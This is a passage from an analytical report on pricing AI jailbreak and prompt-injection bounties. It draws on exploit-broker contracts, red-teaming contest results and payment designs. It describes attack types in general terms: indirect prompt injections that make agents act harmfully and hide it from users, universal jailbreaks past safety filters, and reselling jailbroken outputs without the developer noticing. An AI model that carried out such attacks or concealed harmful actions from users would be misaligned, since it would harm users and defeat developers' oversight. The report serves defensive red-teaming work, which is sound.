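| Eight exploits stolen from an American defence contractor, sold to the Russian broker Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |
| Adobe Reader exploit, sold to Hacking Team by the broker Netragard in 2014 | $80,500 |
| Three Flash exploits, sold to Hacking Team by Toropov in 2013–2015 | $39,000–$45,000 each |

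The price compilation compares the $20 million that Operation Zero had advertised for a complete attack on a phone with the roughly $162,500 it paid, on average, for each of eight stolen exploits. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the eight exploits may not have provided a complete attack and a thief is in a poor position to bargain. The compilation also counts as sales two deals that, according to Tsyrklevich, Hacking Team negotiated but apparently never completed.

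These prices are a poor guide to what any particular finder could get. Miller received offers of $10,000 and $80,000 from two US agencies for the same Linux flaw. The higher offer required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, and he sold the exploit for $50,000 without that condition.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits held by one anonymous group between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that the underlying flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. The rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year mentioned earlier also comes from their data.

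Flaws that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. Sellers may have sold the ones they expected to stop working soon, or sold the same flaw to several customers. This shorter figure is the better guide for a broker. Logan Brown, head of the broker Exodus Intelligence, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

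RAND's data come from a single source and may not be typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the data measure how often flaws became public, not how often another attacker found them in secret. But most exploits stop being useful because the flaw is made public, so the rate of disclosure is the right measure for pricing them.

Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. If buyers can't tell in advance which flaws will last, they have good reason to make part of the price depend on how long each one lasts.

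### Contracts that divide the risk

Hacking Team's contracts usually split the payment into instalments, which stopped if the software's maker fixed the flaw. The table gives the terms of four deals. The fourth, which would have been exclusive, apparently fell through.

| Exploit | Price | First payment | Monthly payments while the flaw remained unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Flash exploit | $45,000 | $20,000 | $15,000, then $10,000 |
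| Second Flash exploit | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000, then $10,000 |
| Third Flash exploit | $39,000 | $23,400 | $7,800, then $7,800 |
| Windows exploit | $95,000 | $47,500 | Four of $11,875 |

Netragard's standard contract also spread out the payments for exploits above $40,000. The buyer paid half first and a quarter in each of two later instalments, with a pro rata reduction if a patch arrived before the last payment. For cheaper exploits, the buyer paid the whole price after a month.

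These instalments mainly protected Hacking Team against an exploit that failed almost at once, and shifted little of the long-term risk to Toropov. If his first exploit had an average life of 1.4 years and a constant risk of discovery, its $45,000 contract was worth about $43,000 to him. Adobe, which made Flash, didn't patch the flaw for almost 18 months, long after the last payment was due.

Instalments may also discourage sellers from reselling an exploit, since a second buyer might expose it and end the payments. The NATO Association of Canada gives this as the reason instalments became customary. In the proposed Windows deal, the seller would still have had $47,500 to lose after the first payment. This deterrent weakens with each payment and disappears after the last one.

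A seller can also guarantee a replacement. Toropov offered to replace an exploit if Adobe patched it within two months, provided Hacking Team paid him in full at once. Hacking Team still bought his third exploit in instalments, but when Adobe patched that flaw within a month, he gave the company another exploit for free. Such a guarantee is useful only if the seller has another exploit that the same patch doesn't close. Hacking Team worried that one patch might close both of Toropov's first two exploits because they were very similar. Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second until Hacking Team's emails leaked that July.

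*Broker Outbids Apple Bug Bounty Program by Hundreds of Thousands of Dollars* (Hackett, 2016) reports that Exodus offered up to $500,000 for a flaw, more than double Apple's top bounty, plus a possible "quarterly bonus" for keeping the find secret. The bonus gives a finder a continuing reason not to tell the software's maker, but it can't stop someone else from finding and reporting the same flaw.

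Customers can avoid the risk of buying individual flaws by paying a flat annual fee for everything a supplier finds. Exodus charged subscribers at least $200,000 a year. Other suppliers promise to keep a complete spying product working for a set period, so they must replace any exploit that fails. A supplier with many exploits can absorb these losses more easily than a freelancer with one.

Hacking Team also took on some of the risk itself by hiring a finder in Singapore for about $60,000 a year, with a bonus of roughly $20,000 when he delivered an exploit. He would have kept his salary even if he had found nothing.

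The way a buyer uses an exploit can affect how long the flaw lasts. An agency that uses an exploit widely is more likely to expose it, and may then owe the seller no further instalments. Lawfare describes the US National Security Agency as more cautious than other agencies about using exploits, because it needs access to its targets for years. A seller paid in instalments would do better with a cautious buyer, even at a somewhat lower price.

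### Prices for part of a chain

A finder who has only one exploit in a chain can still sell it. One Netragard seller had an exploit for escaping a sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a program runs risky content. It had sold on its own for $120,000 without exclusive rights, and was later offered with a Flash exploit for $215,000 with exclusive rights. Because the rights differed, it is impossible to tell how much of the higher price was for the sandbox escape.

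Netragard's sellers reused sandbox escapes in exploits for different programs, so a buyer that already has one needs only a way into the program it is targeting. Hacking Team apparently bought its Adobe Reader exploit without the sandbox escape. When it wanted the exploit to work on a newer version of Windows, the seller asked for another $30,000.

A jailbreak can be part of a similar chain. For example, a technique that gets past a developer's filter may be useless if the model still refuses, but valuable when combined with one that overcomes the refusal. A developer that pays only for complete attacks may not hear about either technique until someone combines them.

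### What instalments do to the price

Suppose a broker offers $1 million for an exploit: $400,000 at once and four quarterly payments of $150,000, each due only if the flaw still works. If the flaw has an 85% chance of surviving each quarter, the expected payment is

$400,000 + $150,000 × (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴) ≈ $806,000.

The seller has a 52% chance of receiving the full $1 million and a 15% chance of receiving only the first $400,000. The calculation leaves out interest and the chance that the buyer refuses to pay.

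This table shows how the value depends on the flaw's average life, assuming a constant risk of discovery.

| Basis for the estimate | Average life | Chance of surviving each quarter | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, all flaws | 6.9 years | 96% | $948,000 |
| The example | 1.5 years | 85% | $806,000 |
| RAND, flaws bought from others | 1.4 years | 84% | $792,000 |
| Brown's estimate | 1 year | 78% | $734,000 |

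Many sellers would accept less than $806,000 if the buyer paid all at once. DeSombre Bernsen describes small exploit firms that depend on one or two sales a year to cover their costs. A broker that holds many exploits can more easily bear the loss of one, so a single payment of $750,000 could suit both sides.

Instalments are most useful when the two sides disagree about how long the flaw will last. A seller who thinks the flaw has a 95% chance of surviving each quarter values the contract at about $929,000, while a buyer who puts the chance at 75% expects to pay about $708,000. Both can accept this contract without agreeing on the odds, whereas the seller might reject any single payment the buyer was willing to make. A developer can't simply copy these terms, because it wants the flaw to stop working.

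### Is there a similar market for jailbreaks?

Records of exploit sales are not a reliable guide to jailbreak prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists about 150 prices, none of them for defeating an AI model's safeguards. People may still trade jailbreaks. The compilation covers exploits and spyware sold for offensive use, mostly to governments, so it could easily miss jailbreak sales between criminals. Private sales of any kind rarely leave a public record.

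Besides the developers, finders have at least one legitimate buyer, Mozilla's 0DIN, whose rewards a developer may have to match. But 0DIN buys jailbreaks for defensive testing, so its existence is not evidence of demand from attackers.

Fixes would hurt sellers of jailbreaks more than they hurt sellers of software exploits. A software exploit can keep some value after a patch because many users are slow to install it. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) describes prices falling as makers release patches and more people install them. Exodus bought exploits for flaws that already had a patch. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, users have no unpatched copies, so a jailbreak loses its resale value as soon as an update stops it.

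Jailbreaks are also easy to copy, since many are ordinary text that a customer can paste into a message or post on a forum. A jailbreak that spreads this way may lose its resale price while it still works, because buyers can get it free. Its value to the developer doesn't fall in the same way, and wider circulation may even increase the damage that a repair would prevent.

A seller could keep a jailbreak prompt secret by selling the model's answers instead, much as spyware firms sell access to a phone without handing over the exploit. Customers could test the service with their own requests before paying, so the seller could show that the jailbreak works without revealing it. But the seller would have to keep accounts open with the developer, whose staff might notice the traffic.

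### What resale does to the price floor

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A jailbreak for a downloaded copy can work indefinitely, because the developer cannot retrain that copy. But someone who has the weights can also remove much of the safety training by fine-tuning, so they have little reason to buy a jailbreak.

Open-weight models also limit the price of jailbreaks for closed models. A criminal will pay only for what the closed model does better than the best unrestricted one. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 probably had little resale value, since weaker models could do the same work.

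In the earlier example, a finder who gained $1,000 worth of reputation from a valid report needed a bounty of at least $9,000 to cover the cost of searching. Suppose a jailbreak for a closed model would earn a criminal $10,000 a month. The table adds one assumption at a time and shows the bounty that would match a single criminal's best offer. The amounts are invented, and the comparison ignores the finder's conscience and the risk of prosecution, both of which favour the developer.

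| Assumption | Criminal's best offer | Bounty that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak lasts 1.4 years, like a purchased software flaw | $168,000 | $167,000 |
| It lasts only two months | $20,000 | $19,000 |
| An open-weight model would already bring in $8,000 a month | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Free copies also appear after one month | $2,000 | $1,000 |

In the last two rows, the finder's search costs set the floor at $9,000, and the resale offer makes no difference. But the finder could sell the same jailbreak more than once. Ten buyers paying $4,000 each would bring in $40,000, which would raise the floor to $39,000. Easy copying therefore helps a seller who can reach many buyers before any of them shares the prompt.

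Resale should matter most for a jailbreak that unlocks something no open-weight model can do. A government or a well-funded criminal group might pay far more than an ordinary bounty for one, especially if it had stayed secret through several updates. Developers have little reason to raise a bounty to compete with other buyers when a jailbreak only enables common fraud or rude language.

The same alternatives lower the price ceiling. If fraudsters can switch to an open-weight model that works nearly as well, blocking the Welsh trick prevents little fraud overall. The developer may still avoid most of its own losses, because the fraudsters will have stopped using its product.

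## What jailbreak competitions show about the cost of finding failures

The price floor depends on search costs as well as on resale. Competitions are the best public source of data on those costs, because their organisers record failed attempts as well as successful ones. A sponsor fixes the prize fund in advance and participants share it under published rules, so nobody knows the payment per success until the contest ends.

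### The main contests

The largest contest with published results ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios, without knowing which model was which. They could attack directly in chat or through material the agent would read (indirect prompt injection). Automated judges gave instant verdicts, and the institute's staff heard appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, that more than 62,000 succeeded, and that every model failed in every scenario.

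Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the $171,800 prize fund was to be divided:

| What earned the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| A high place in rankings by number of successes | $86,000 |
| A share for each success | $45,000 |
| Being first to defeat one model in all of a week's scenarios | $25,800 |
| Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused | $10,000 |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 |

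Each person could count only one success for each combination of model and scenario. The rules banned automated tools.

A later, harder contest covered only indirect prompt injection. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

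Anthropic set a much harder goal when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block jailbreaks. In the first of two tests, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. It then let the public test a version that blocked fewer harmless requests, for a week in February 2025. HackerOne counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four teams got through all eight levels of questions and shared $55,000, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak.

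The largest prize fund so far is the $300,000 for Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, launched in October 2026. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors and reports that new scenarios would appear weekly until November 2. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants attack agents in the software that customers use. Neither Gray Swan nor the sponsors appear to have published results yet.

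### Prize money per success

Dividing each prize fund by the number of successes gives very different figures:

| Contest | Prize money | Successes | Per success | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | 62,000 | $2.77 | 10 cents |
| Indirect prompt injection | $40,000 | 8,648 | $4.63 | 15 cents |
| Anthropic's public test | $55,000 | 4 | $13,750 | 18 cents at most |

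OpenAI's $50,000 reward for one universal biology jailbreak would pay for about 18,000 successes at the first rate or 10,800 at the second. It exceeds the indirect prompt injection contest's prize fund. Payment per attempt differs far less than payment per success, which suggests that most of the gap in payment per success comes from differences in how often attempts succeed.

These figures don't account for participants' time. Suppose an attempt takes one minute and a participant's time is worth $30 an hour. The agent challenge needed about 29 attempts per success, so each success took about $14.50 worth of time and earned $2.77 in prize money. In the indirect prompt injection contest, each success took about $15.70 worth of time and earned $4.63. The one-minute figure is a guess, but attempts would have to take about ten seconds each for the agent challenge to pay $30 an hour.

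People took part anyway, partly because they received more than money. They could attack many models, some of them unreleased, and get an immediate verdict on each submission. The ten highest scorers in the agent challenge were offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Gray Swan's first championship, in September 2024, also promised winners priority for jobs and internships, according to Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*. The company advertises its weekly contests, called *Proving Ground*, as a way to build a record that leads to paid security work.

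The figures aren't market prices either, because sponsors set the size of the fund before anyone knew how many successes there would be. If participants in the agent challenge had found twice as many, each would have been worth half as much, although the cost of finding each one would have been the same.

Gray Swan (2025) paid prizes to 161 people, about 8% of participants, and held back winnings of less than $100 for future contests. The number of successes was a poor guide to a winner's prize. The top five each had 924 successes, probably the most the rules allowed, but their prizes ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, or about $4 to $10 per success. Much of the difference must have come from being first.

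The counts also include variants, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario. A successful attack that differed from another by one character counted as a new success. One family of nearly identical attacks accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

Counting each broken combination of model and scenario only once greatly raises the price per failure. The agent challenge had at most 968 such combinations, so it paid at least $177 for each. The later contest paid about $105 each for roughly 380 broken combinations, a count estimated from the sample of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for further tests. A developer could therefore quote either $2.77 or $177 per failure from the agent challenge, depending on whether it counts a reworded attack as a new failure.

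### The cost of one universal jailbreak

Anthropic's public test gives a better idea of what a universal jailbreak costs to find, because its organisers estimated how many hours participants worked. At $30 an hour, 3,700 hours of work is worth $111,000, or about $27,750 for each of the four teams that passed every level. Those teams were paid half that on average. If only the universal jailbreak counts, finding one took the full $111,000 worth of work.

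OpenAI's $50,000 would pay for about 1,670 hours of searching at the same rate. RAND used a cost of $210,000 a year for an exploit developer, or roughly $100 an hour, and at that rate the money would pay for only 500 hours.

These sums overstate what one good finder would need. The 339 participants worked separately, many must have repeated each other's failed ideas, and some were beginners. An expert might have found the same jailbreak in a small fraction of the total. But nobody knew before the test which participant would find it, so a developer has to attract several capable people and give each of them reason to expect payment.

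In the formula for the price floor, this uncertainty appears as a low chance of success, *q*. The average participant spent about 11 hours, worth $327 at $30 an hour, and about one entry in 85 succeeded. Dividing $327 by that chance gives the same $27,750. Since the average prize was $13,750, a typical participant would have needed to value the credit for winning at about $14,000, enjoy the work, or be too optimistic about the odds. Only the first two are a sound basis for a programme that has to attract finders every year.

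Nobody beat the version of the filter that refused many harmless requests, but four teams beat the more permissive version. Different people took part under different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Still, a developer that relaxes its filters should expect the cost of finding a jailbreak to fall.

### Successes rose in line with attempts

In the indirect prompt injection contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so a late attempt was about as likely to succeed as an early one. Participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. In software bounty programs, by contrast, Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries fell off in the months after launch.

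The count of successes could keep rising in a straight line long after participants had stopped finding new weaknesses. The organisers released new scenarios during the contest, nobody retrained the models in response to the attacks, and participants could reuse successful attacks elsewhere. Successes against several models rose faster for a while after roughly 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may be when somebody found an effective strategy and others began reusing it.

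Retraining a model on more attacks can leave it more vulnerable than retraining it on fewer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study that ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One program produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately, then attacked both versions with three methods the model hadn't seen. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 difficult cases, and the version trained on the smaller one failed in 11.

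A gap of that size between two groups of 40 could be due to chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the study's four comparisons. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition. Both programs had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured wording, so a program could pass them by rewording the same approach. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much that was new early on. People in a contest may be more inventive than these programs, but a prize for each success tempts them to reword the same approach too.

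A straight line means that a developer can buy almost any number of working attacks at a steady cost. But the value of each one falls, because the first attack that works in a new scenario reveals a weakness, while the hundredth may add only a training example. A developer would learn more about the model's remaining weaknesses by tracking how many attempts it takes to defeat the model in a scenario where it had previously resisted attacks.

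Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or one new scenario for every 920 attempts. If each attempt took a minute and labor cost $30 an hour, that is about $460 of work per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced, so more attacks on them could reveal new methods but not new scenarios.

### A small group did most of the work

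The 50 most active participants in that contest, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts and 88% of successes. If the same people led both counts, each made about 4,800 attempts and had about 150 successes. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and between two and three successes.

Those shares suggest that persistence mattered at least as much as skill. The group made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, so its success rate per attempt was no higher than everyone else's. If each attempt took a minute, its members each spent about 80 hours over three weeks. They may have chosen harder models and scenarios, in which case their success rate understates their skill.

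Other results are better evidence that skill matters. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single person. These are the attacks a developer should most want to hear about, and without a handful of the participants, the organisers could have missed nearly all of them.

In the agent challenge, the top ten made up about 0.5% of participants but had about 9,000 successes (14% of the total) and earned $53,712 (31% of the prize money). Five of them apparently reached the maximum score, so the counts understate what they could have done. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 163 teams registered for that earlier contest but only 35 broke at least one defence, in 137,063 chats. Some of the other teams may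 have entered only to build defences.

This fits the split between incidental and professional finders in Google's software programme. The least a developer can pay for hard failures depends on what a few dozen people will accept, and the average entrant's willingness to work for a few dollars is weak evidence of that amount. But a developer that hired only last year's winners could miss some failures, because in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the group defeated scenarios that its best member could not.

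Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people still belong to the community's online channel, but Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them engaged. Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in presenting skilled testers as scarce, but the concentration in its published data supports the general point.

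### Attacks on robust models carry over to weaker ones

After the indirect prompt injection contest, the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. The 276 that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, often worked on other weak models, but they succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the nearest percentage point.

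*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, highlights the same asymmetry. The agent challenge had already shown it with different models and scenarios. According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15% to 50% of attacks in that challenge carried over, depending on the model.

The direction of these results is more certain than the exact rates. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and a few people may have written many of them. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on.

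A report of an attack on a robust model is worth more than that model's developer would pay, because the attack may also work on other companies' models. Suppose an attack is worth $1,000 to each of the nine participating companies if it works on that company's model, and an attack that defeats one company's model has a 60% chance of working on each of the other eight companies' models. Its expected value to all nine is $5,800. The company whose model it defeated would pay at most $1,000, and the other eight may never hear about it.

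Shared sponsorship solves part of this problem. Developers that sponsored the agent challenge received all the attack data. In the later contest, each company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so Google would not receive an attack on Opus 4.5 even if it also worked on Gemini. The British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

The developer of a robust model has little reason to pay for attacks shown to work only on weaker ones, because it can run them itself at almost no cost and pay for the few that succeed. A company with a weak model can find many of its own failures cheaply by replaying attacks that worked on competitors' stronger models, if it can get hold of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that replaying the best attacks from the spring contest defeated most models, including ones that had not taken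 part, in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

### Are failures becoming more expensive to find?

Fredrikson thinks newer models take longer to defeat. If so, a bounty set last year will attract fewer reports this year. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants defeated some open models within minutes. The best-protected models took many hours, but clever participants could usually defeat them within about a day. Fredrikson told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

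The two large contests seem at first to agree, at least for the strongest models:

| Contest | Attempts per success, all models | Most robust model | Least robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | 29 | 68 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 15 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Indirect prompt injection, later models | 31 | 200 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 12 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The average barely changed, but the most robust model in the later contest took about three times as many attempts to defeat as the most robust model in the spring. However, an attack in the later contest usually also had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. Of the attacks that got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, only 23.7% also met the requirements for its final answer. Without those requirements, the success rate against Opus 4.5 would have been about 2% (0.5% divided by 0.237), or one success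 in 47 attempts. At that rate, Opus 4.5 looks slightly easier to defeat than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even with this correction, the two contests are hard to compare, because the later one used only indirect attacks. In the spring contest, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. (A session can contain many attempts, so these rates are higher than the rates per attempt.) An all-indirect contest should therefore have been easier for attackers, and adjusting for that would make Opus 4.5 look more robust again. The scenarios also changed, and participants in the later contest had only one turn to succeed. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two contests whether the cost of defeating a leading model rose or fell.

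Replaying the same attacks on two generations of a model gives a cleaner comparison. The 2,679 attacks from the later contest succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed 344 of those attacks against the older model, which put it at a disadvantage. But even if all 344 worked again, the older model would have failed on about 37% of the rest, and the newer one on at most about 18%. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly harder to defeat with existing attacks. People who adapt their attacks to it would succeed more than 16% of the time, but the comparison doesn't measure how much longer they would take.

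Gray Swan held rounds of its indirect prompt injection contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. New scenarios keep developers from training on the test, but they make success rates hard to compare across rounds, so a trend is hard to identify. The participants also change, and those who return bring attacks and experience from earlier rounds, so the number of attempts per success could stay level even while the models improve.

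The organisers could separate these effects by including the same older model in every round and reusing a few secret scenarios. If participants took the same time to defeat the old model in each round but longer to defeat the new ones, the new models would be harder to defeat. Faster defeats of the old model would show that participants had become more skilled. Prize funds can't replace this test. Gray Swan's went from $40,000 in 2024 to $171,800, back to $40,000 and then to $300,000, and these changes followed the size of each contest and the number of sponsors at least as much as the difficulty of the work.

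Automation also makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI built GPT-Red, its automated attacker, because existing ways of searching for failures could not keep up with its models. As such tools improve, developers can find the failures that are easiest to find before a contest begins. People would then be left with the failures that take longest to find, and the cost per human success would rise even if the model as a whole had become no harder to defeat.

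## Ways to arrange the payment

The cost of finding a failure and the value of fixing it limit the reward, but a developer must still decide when to pay and on what conditions. Suppose it has settled on $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. It could pay the whole amount as soon as it has reproduced the jailbreak, or it could use a holdback, paying part of the reward later and only if the report or the repair meets a stated condition.

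### Full payment on verification

A developer that pays in full once it has reproduced the failure bears all the risk that the repair fails, but it can allow for that risk in the price. If it expects some fixes to fail, it can offer a little less for every report instead of arguing about each one afterwards. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?* finds a similar relation in software, where a company whose flaws are harder to patch does best to offer a smaller bounty. A developer that buys many reports can also absorb a few losses, as a broker with many exploits can.

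The main weakness of a fixed reward is that it gives the finder no reason to show more than the minimum. The developer can correct this without delaying payment by paying more for jailbreaks that unlock more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this when testing its newer filters, raising rewards for universal jailbreaks and cutting them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Anthropic also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. If the multipliers compound, five such answers raise a reward by 28%.

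### Holding part of the reward back

A developer worried about regression might pay $30,000 immediately and another $20,000 after a year if the fix still works. If there are three releases in that year and each has a 20% chance of losing the fix, the finder has a 51% chance of receiving the second payment, so it is worth $10,240 on average. The developer saves $20,000 if the fix fails, but that covers only half a month of the expected damage from a failure like the Welsh trick, which is $40,000 a month.

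The holdback can instead depend on how widely the technique works. The developer keeps a set of forbidden requests secret and pays the last $10,000 only if the jailbreak works on those too. A finder with a broad technique might expect to pass 80% of the time, which gives this part an expected value of $8,000. The developer can run the test within days on the unrepaired model, so the quality of the repair doesn't affect the result. It should choose the secret requests before it sees the report, because afterwards it could pick requests that the technique is likely to fail on.

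Testing the technique on the next model takes longer, and the result is harder to interpret. If the developer has trained that model on the report, the technique will probably fail because the report was useful, and the finder would be paid less than if the developer had repaired the problem badly. A fairer test uses a model that the developer hasn't trained on the report, such as a version already in development or another company's model. Because attacks seldom carry over from weak models to robust ones, success on a second robust model is better evidence that the technique is broad than success on a weak one.

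### Paying for further work

A developer can rerun the original prompts on each new version at almost no cost. A retest fee pays the finder for the harder work of adapting the technique to the new version. At $100 an hour, roughly RAND's figure for an exploit developer, an eight-hour retest costs $800. The Welsh example left about $108,000 a year for testing, which would easily cover three such retests. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* reports, from a theoretical model, that adding paid experts can make a bounty programme more efficient even though fewer other people take part. But a flat fee gives the finder no reason to search hard, and the developer can't tell whether a search that found nothing was careful.

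A renewed payment goes to a finder who shows that an old failure occurs again in a released version. It might be $12,500, a quarter of the original reward. The developer pays this and can avoid it by retesting for old failures before release.

The developer might add a $5,000 bonus for explaining the cause if the finder's written predictions about where the failure will occur hold on the unrepaired model. For a good finder with a 60% chance of earning it, the bonus is worth $3,000 on average. In the Welsh example, passing tests on such predicted cases raised the expected benefit of a fix by about $48,000, so the developer could justify a larger bonus. The developer should pay only for predictions that hold, because AI can write plausible explanations with little effort. OpenAI's bonus for high-quality security reports has a similar purpose.

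### A prize that grows until someone claims it

The developer could also offer a prize that starts at $10,000, rises by $5,000 a month until someone claims it, and then drops back to $10,000. If the developer doesn't know the price floor, it can use the amount claimed as a rough estimate of what the work costs.

But a rising prize also rewards delay. Let *P* be the current prize and *h* the chance each month that retraining or a rival's report makes the jailbreak worthless. A finder who already has a working jailbreak gains by waiting another month if

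(1 − *h*) × (*P* + $5,000) > *P*.

With *h* at 10%, this is true until the prize reaches $45,000. Someone who found the jailbreak when the prize was $25,000 would keep it secret for four months. A developer could avoid this delay by raising the prize only occasionally and promising the increase to people who have already reported.

The table compares the designs on the three ways in which a repair can fall short.

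| Design | Partial fix | Regression | Symptom suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment on verification | Developer bears the loss; a bypass can earn a new bounty | Developer bears the loss | Developer bears the loss |
| Holdback until the fix has lasted | Finder has a reason to hide bypasses | Finder pays for the developer's later training | Finder is paid as long as the tests miss the failure |
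| Holdback for success on held-out tasks or another model | Supplies varied examples for a broader repair | Supplies tests to rerun | Helps only if the tasks vary the setting |
| Retest fee | Reveals bypasses if the finder adapts the attack | Reveals the loss soon after each release | Helps if the finder tries new settings |
| Renewed payment | No help unless a variant counts as a return | Gives finders a direct reason to look | No help until the failure shows |
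| Bonus for the cause | Helps the developer repair related forms | Supplies tests to rerun | Most useful, because the predictions cover new settings |
| Growing prize | Attracts bypasses once the price is high enough | Attracts reports, perhaps after a delay | Helps only if someone finds the failure in use |

### The case against paying for a lasting fix

The holdback tied to a lasting fix is the obvious choice for a developer that wants to pay for results. The argument against it runs as follows:

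1. After the report, the developer controls the repair, the later training and the releases.
2. A finder whose pay depends on how long the fix lasts therefore bears a risk that the finder can do little to reduce.
3. Finders want extra pay for bearing risk, so the developer has to offer a larger reward.
4. The developer saves money whenever it rules that the fix has failed.
5. A finder waiting for the holdback can lose it by reporting a way around the fix.

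It follows that the developer should pay for the report and bear the risk of the repair itself.

There is strong evidence that the developer has control over a report's value. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, coverage depended heavily on how thorough the repair was, and a rule change like the one for Fable 5.1 can remove part of a report's value.

It doesn't follow that developers would let fixes fail to save money. If careless training doubled the chance of losing the Welsh fix at each release from 20% to 40%, the expected holdback would fall from $10,240 to $4,320, saving the developer about $5,900, but the damage avoided would fall by $93,000. A developer that judges fixes harshly, by contrast, loses only some goodwill. If the contract counts a fix as failed after a single successful attempt, the developer can nearly always find one by running enough trials.

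The finder's silence is a more serious problem, because whoever found the original technique is often best placed to get around the repair. Suppose that person finds a bypass a month later. Reporting it would earn them $5,000 but forfeit a holdback worth about $10,000. Exploit brokers pay in instalments to buy this kind of silence.

A developer could remove the penalty by promising that finders never lose a holdback because of their own reports. Finders would then have a good reason to report a bypass before anyone else did. This would address the fifth point, but the developer would still be judging its own fix.

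### Does a lasting fix show better work?

A defender of the holdback can reply that how long a fix lasts depends partly on how thorough the report is. A finder who traces the Welsh trick to the exercise framing makes a broad repair possible, and that repair should last longer than one based on a single prompt. Paying for fixes that last would then reward careful work.

We can judge this reply using the informativeness principle from Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The principle applies when an employer can't observe a worker's effort directly. Adding another measure to the contract is worthwhile if and only if it gives information about what the worker did beyond what the existing measures provide. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that less uncertainty about the worker's effort means the worker needs less extra pay for bearing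 risk.

Holmström rejects the simple reading of the rule that pay should depend only on what a worker controls, and says that pay should depend on information that arrives late if it is valuable. The finder's lack of control over retraining is therefore not enough to rule out a holdback.

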